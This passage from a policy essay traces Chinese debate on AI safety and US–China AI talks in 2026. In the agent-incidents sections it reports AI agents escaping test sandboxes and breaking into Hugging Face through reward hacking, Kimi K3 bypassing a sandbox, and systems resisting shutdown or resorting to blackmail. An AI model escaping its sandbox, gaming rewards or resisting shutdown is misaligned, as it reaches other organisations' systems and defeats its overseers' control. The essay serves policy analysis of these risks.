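Chinese participants most often wanted Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. They also doubted that the United States would keep an agreement, and American readers had similar doubts about China. By late June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) was complaining that American institutions, companies and politicians were smearing Chinese AI despite the May agreement, so the summit had not produced much goodwill.

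The day before the conference, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. No major Western democracy joined. Its offer of training and infrastructure help to developing countries resembles the openness that Cai asked for. But its members did not set it up to manage catastrophic risk, and without the United States it could not bind American laboratories. At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva earlier that month, most non-government groups that made submissions ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own capacity.

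Cai had warned about restrictions on open models as though the pressure for them would come from Washington. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was itself considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. But the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to keep their weights private.

Concordia AI held its own forum on frontier and agentic AI safety at the conference. The speakers included Xue Lan, Yoshua Bengio, Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and the UN's Amandeep Singh Gill. The forum covered open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance, according to AI Safety in China. The May articles by Xiao, Sun and Cai had not mentioned AI that improves itself. Concordia AI also launched a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier models at the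 forum. In May, Concordia AI had reported that developers were getting better at preventing misuse but not at preventing loss of control.

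## Agent incidents and the dispute over open models: August to December 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Chinese scholars who wrote about loss of control had to rely on forecasts and laboratory experiments. Then AI agents built by American developers escaped their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open models. The incidents were far from catastrophic, but they were real cases of AI acting outside human direction. Xiao Qian of CISS used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for US–China talks. The break-in also complicated the argument over whether Chinese companies should keep publishing their strongest models, because Hugging Face had turned to one of those models for help.

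Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, also apparently bypassed its restrictions, though reports differ on who tested it. According to a Reuters explainer that NDTV carried in September, it bypassed a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for testing software) belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. But Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke credits the finding to an American firm, Frontier Security, in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Both could be right, because Reuters doesn't say who ran the test, and Frontier Security may have used one of the testing tools that the British institute publishes. Neither account describes Kimi K3 reaching anyone else's systems.

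### Xiao Qian's plan for the talks

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposed topics for the government dialogue agreed on in May. *Foreign Policy* published the article on 31 August, and CISS posted it in English and Chinese on 3 September. She thought the two governments increasingly agreed that AI safety matters but trusted each other less. Washington had restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters. A Chinese vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba had banned the model internally.

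In May she had asked only Washington to change. Now she also wrote that Beijing "has yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" for the talks, which let the United States propose many of the topics. The Chinese translation keeps this criticism.

Xiao took her three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that Yoshua Bengio leads.

| Risk | What she proposes | Prospects, in her view |
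|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors, starting with cyberattacks and biology | Measures to reduce cyber incidents, agreed categories of protected infrastructure, voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities, compatible watermarks, cooperation against terrorists and fraud | The clearest chance of early cooperation |
| Malfunctions of frontier systems | Agreement on test methods, testing before release, incident reports and responsible release; a joint technical working group | Some room to agree despite competition |
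| Systemic risks, such as harm to children and disruption of jobs and education | Practical cooperation, with no specific measure | Possibly the least politically sensitive |

Xiao puts misuse first because it offers the best chance of an early agreement, so the order doesn't show which danger she fears most. The International AI Safety Report lists loss of control under malfunctions. Xiao doesn't use the terms "loss of control", "catastrophic" or "existential". Her proposals on malfunctions would still affect Chinese companies more than anything she suggested in May, since an agreement on testing before release would apply to DeepSeek as well as OpenAI.

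Some of Xiao's remedies for misuse don't fit the category. A voluntary list of forbidden cyberattacks, for example, could only restrain governments, because a terrorist group will not sign it. In the Chinese version the category is simply "misuse of AI technology", which would cover governments as well. The English wording is closer to what Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had said he wanted to discuss. Xiao also names biological misuse as a starting point but proposes no measure specific to it, although the scientists who met in London in April had already asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

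### What the Chinese model did at Hugging Face

Xiao cites the Hugging Face break-in as proof that countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly. She writes that the escaped agent was "contained with assistance from an open-source Chinese model developed by Z.ai", also known as Zhipu.

The press accounts describe a smaller role for the model, GLM-5.2. According to the Reuters explainer, Hugging Face used it to analyse the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese models, calls this part of the company's "defensive response". Neither account credits GLM-5.2 with stopping the agents. Xiao's "assistance" is still defensible, because analysing what an intruder did can help people decide what access to cut off to contain it.

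It is also a weak example of international cooperation, because Hugging Face could use the published weights like anyone else, without anyone in China having to act. The case better supports Fu Ying's argument in Paris that open models help people find and fix security problems. An investigator's request to explain attack code looks a lot like an attacker's, so a model trained to refuse attackers will sometimes refuse investigators too, while a less restricted model helps both.

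### Who would answer the phone

Xiao's most original point is what she calls the "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist safety groups know most about frontier AI, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis.

If an agent from an American laboratory got into the control system of a Chinese port, the engineers who understand the agent would have no authority to speak to Beijing. The officials with that authority may not know whether the agent could have done this by accident, or whom to ask. Chinese officials would have to judge an American explanation that only a few Chinese engineers could check.

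Xiao proposes starting with AI emergency contact points at the relevant agencies in each country, which could grow into a fuller crisis system. They would handle serious accidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, large cyber incidents and notices of software flaws. She also wants permanent links between officials and technical experts, without which neither side would understand the messages it received. The proposal is modest enough to happen, and more specific than the incident channel she asked the two countries to explore in May.

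No one is obliged to use a contact point, though. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon affair. She also objects that such lines only help after something has gone wrong. Alex Colville, who had criticised Western readings of Chinese AI safety in 2025, was by now at the Australian think tank ASPI. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (2026), Colville points out that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Chinese officials would therefore probably learn of an accident but could still keep it secret.

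Xiao writes that another obstacle is the need for places where researchers can disagree openly without political or professional consequences for themselves or their institutions, and without worrying that it will be harder to travel afterwards. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. She blames neither government for this fear, but it is another reason to be cautious about interpreting any Chinese scholar's silence on a sensitive subject.

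### Framework 3.0 and AI that speeds itself up

In September, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Thorbecke, it warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control.

Earlier versions treated the danger as hypothetical, though in 2025 the drafters added a scenario in which a sudden leap in intelligence comes before AI copies itself and seeks power, according to the Reuters explainer. In version 3.0, they describe the acceleration as already visible but leave open whether people could lose control.

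AI can speed up its own development without escaping anyone's control, as long as people still have time to check each new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model takes 12 months to develop, each later one takes 20 percent less time than the last, and a proper safety check always takes three months. The eighth model would take only about two and a half months, so after roughly four years developers could build a new model faster than anyone could check the previous one. They would then have to wait for the checks, skip them or let AI do them.

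Specialists have read the framework partly as diplomacy. Thorbecke thinks TC260 published an English version for Western readers. Concordia AI presented the framework on 23 September as a guide to Beijing's thinking before Xi met Trump. Earlier that month, it had reported that China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and biological risks. Both readings are plausible, but the warning was not new. An expert commentary on the previous version, published on the regulator's website, had already said that the principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

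According to Thorbecke, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. If so, foreigners who search Chinese papers for "recursive self-improvement" will miss some of this research.

The foreign policy scholars were slower than the standards committee to address self-improving AI. Xiao's August article, like the ones from May, doesn't mention it, although Fu Ying and Xue Lan had signed a statement in 2024 that set a red line on it.

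### Whether Chinese developers are too far behind to worry

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, doubted that Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the "type of risk" that worried American companies. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he accepted the need for balance. Xu is not a scholar, and Huawei would gain from faster development because it makes AI chips.

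Some evidence supports his claim. When CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, described AI systems that resisted shutdown or resorted to blackmail, it used examples from OpenAI and Anthropic. Colville looked through Chinese laboratories' technical papers and found none that disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming a third party's systems.

But the papers do describe agents that exploited network access their sandboxes already allowed, and some that crashed the laboratory's own infrastructure. Colville traces this to reward hacking, the flaw behind the Hugging Face break-in. Developers train an agent by giving it a score, and the agent finds a way to get the score without doing the task. In a 2016 OpenAI experiment, an agent learning a boat-racing game outscored human players by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, without ever finishing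 the race. An agent being tested for hacking skills may likewise find that the quickest way to get a high score is to go outside the test environment.

In June, Alibaba's Qwen team called reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of training hard towards an imperfect objective. In a DeepSeek paper, the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warn that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Xue Lan and his co-authors had described reward hacking in 2023 as one way that AI might come to pursue unintended goals. Chinese developers evidently saw it in their own systems without first catching up with OpenAI.

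The scholars also did not share Xu's assumption that a country has to experience a risk before it can take it seriously. Well before any Chinese agent caused a public incident, Zhou Hui wanted the State Council to have the power to suspend dangerous AI development. In 2025 Xue and Fu signed the Shanghai statement, which said some systems already tended to undermine their creators' control. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3 had come to American models, which doesn't suggest that China has years to spare. Lu Chuanying comes closest to Xu's view. He said in January 2025 that current methods would not lead to AGI, but even he called AI safety a good subject for diplomacy.

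Speeding up to experience the risks firsthand would also be a dangerous way to learn about them. OpenAI's accident was public, so Chinese developers can study it without having one of their own.

Brian Tse has another explanation for the gap between the two countries' debates. He thinks Chinese and American experts agree on what the risks are but frame and rank them differently. Tse runs Concordia AI, so he too is outside academia, though he co-wrote its 2024 survey of Chinese views. His explanation fits most of the evidence from 2026. Xiao's categories come from a report that Western scientists also use, and the risks she lists first, cyberattacks and biological misuse, are in the American plan of 2025. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as mostly seeing AI as powerful but governable, while Americans debate whether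 it could threaten humanity.

Tse's view is less convincing if it implies that China and the United States each have a single ranking of risks. CAICT had put loss of control below data leaks, while a scholar at CICIR called it one of two global dangers. Americans were just as divided, since Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI in the same month that the head of Anthropic proposed slowing it down. The order also matters because a ministry may keep putting off work on risks its advisers rank low.

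### Should China publish its strongest models?

Chinese officials were also divided over open models. Xi had encouraged open source without conditions, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* (2026), while the planning ministry tied it to compliance systems. TC260 began drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models. In July the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to Reuters reporting cited by CNAS (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported the same month that analysts thought regulation might soon change.

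China did not crack down on open-weight models that summer. The scholar Graham Webster reasoned in *Will China crack down on open weight models* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that officials could not have thought the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He also wrote that China could gain goodwill from people who build on its technology.

Open releases have brought China large gains. About 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face are now built on Chinese models, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* (2026). The Japanese company Rakuten built its largest model on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's national model uses Alibaba's Qwen. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a research firm, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open releases. Based on how Beijing handled COVID-19,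 she expects it would then close itself off rather than share what had happened.

In October, Beijing proposed new export controls on AI. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), saw the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models but was not yet doing so. Concordia AI also said the controls did not mean the end of open weights.

Export controls are a clumsy way to prevent misuse. If companies can still publish weights online, a criminal abroad can download them even if sales are restricted. If the controls stop publication, they also end most of the benefits that Fu and Webster describe. A rule that restricts only foreigners would leave the same model available to a terrorist in China. The proposal makes more sense as a way to keep a strategic advantage than as protection against a catastrophe.

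Some companies tried a middle course. Concordia AI reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot limited what Kimi would do in offensive hacking. Releasing a model in stages helps when defenders can use the delay. If a model could find 1,000 serious software flaws, and trusted defenders with early access fixed a fifth of the remaining flaws each week, attackers would have about 410 left to exploit when the weights came out four weeks later. The same delay does much less against biological misuse, because nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen in four weeks.

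Chinese scholars had already set out most of the considerations for such a decision but had not agreed on the answer. Cai Cuihong warned in May against using security as a pretext for restricting open models. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the London statement, which criticised open weights. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, offered the most useful position for the autumn. They had thought regulation could wait until models became much more capable. Kimi K3 may well have met that condition, and in August Concordia AI announced that its own risk measures had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. By Liao and Zhang's reasoning, China should then have started assessing its strongest models before release and holding back the most dangerous.

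Such a system depends on good tests. CNAS points out that if officials set the threshold badly, a dangerous open model could pass and spread around the world. This is a better argument for caution than Xiao's Hugging Face example is for openness, because GLM-5.2 helped one company investigate one intrusion, while wrongly clearing a much stronger model could not be undone.

### The September summit and the talks that followed

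Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the talks, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Both sides described the talks favourably, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the Chinese account. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

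The incident channel closely resembles what Xiao had proposed less than a month before, but she may not have persuaded anyone. Participants at the July conference in Shanghai had discussed common incident reports, and her institute had been holding closed meetings on crises since 2025. Her article more likely reflects what people in these unofficial talks already thought was achievable.

Neither government agreed to slow AI development. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Beijing had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and that Trump wrote before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi said that AI must stay under human control. Schaefer's explanation is that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Cai and Wang Yibo had likewise blamed the dangers of the race on Washington's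 pursuit of power.

The most detailed Chinese agenda for the November dialogue came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026) drew on conversations with unnamed sources, including core participants in the Track II talks. It proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The commentary also called for more countries to have a voice, as Cai had in May.

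The commentary goes further than Xiao because it names loss of control as a subject for the official talks and proposes consequences when someone stays silent. Xiao's contact points would let officials call each other, while a reporting duty with a deadline would at least make it possible to show later that one side had hidden something. The commentary doesn't specify the penalty or who would decide that a government had broken the rule.

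On 8 October the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning still would not give a date for the talks and told a reporter to ask the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. By November the two sides had settled on the 27th, United Daily News reported. Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (2026). Both subjects are close to Xiao's proposals on malfunctions. Exchanging practices is also closer to the reciprocity Cai had demanded than spreading American practices around the world, which Bessent had hoped to do in May. Kyle Chan of Brookings nevertheless thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

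Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, only days after Washington tightened its controls on AI technology. Xiao had advised against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (2026). The restrictions did not prevent a friendly meeting, but officials might still share less about their models and accidents while the chip dispute lasts. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that they expected to meet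 again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
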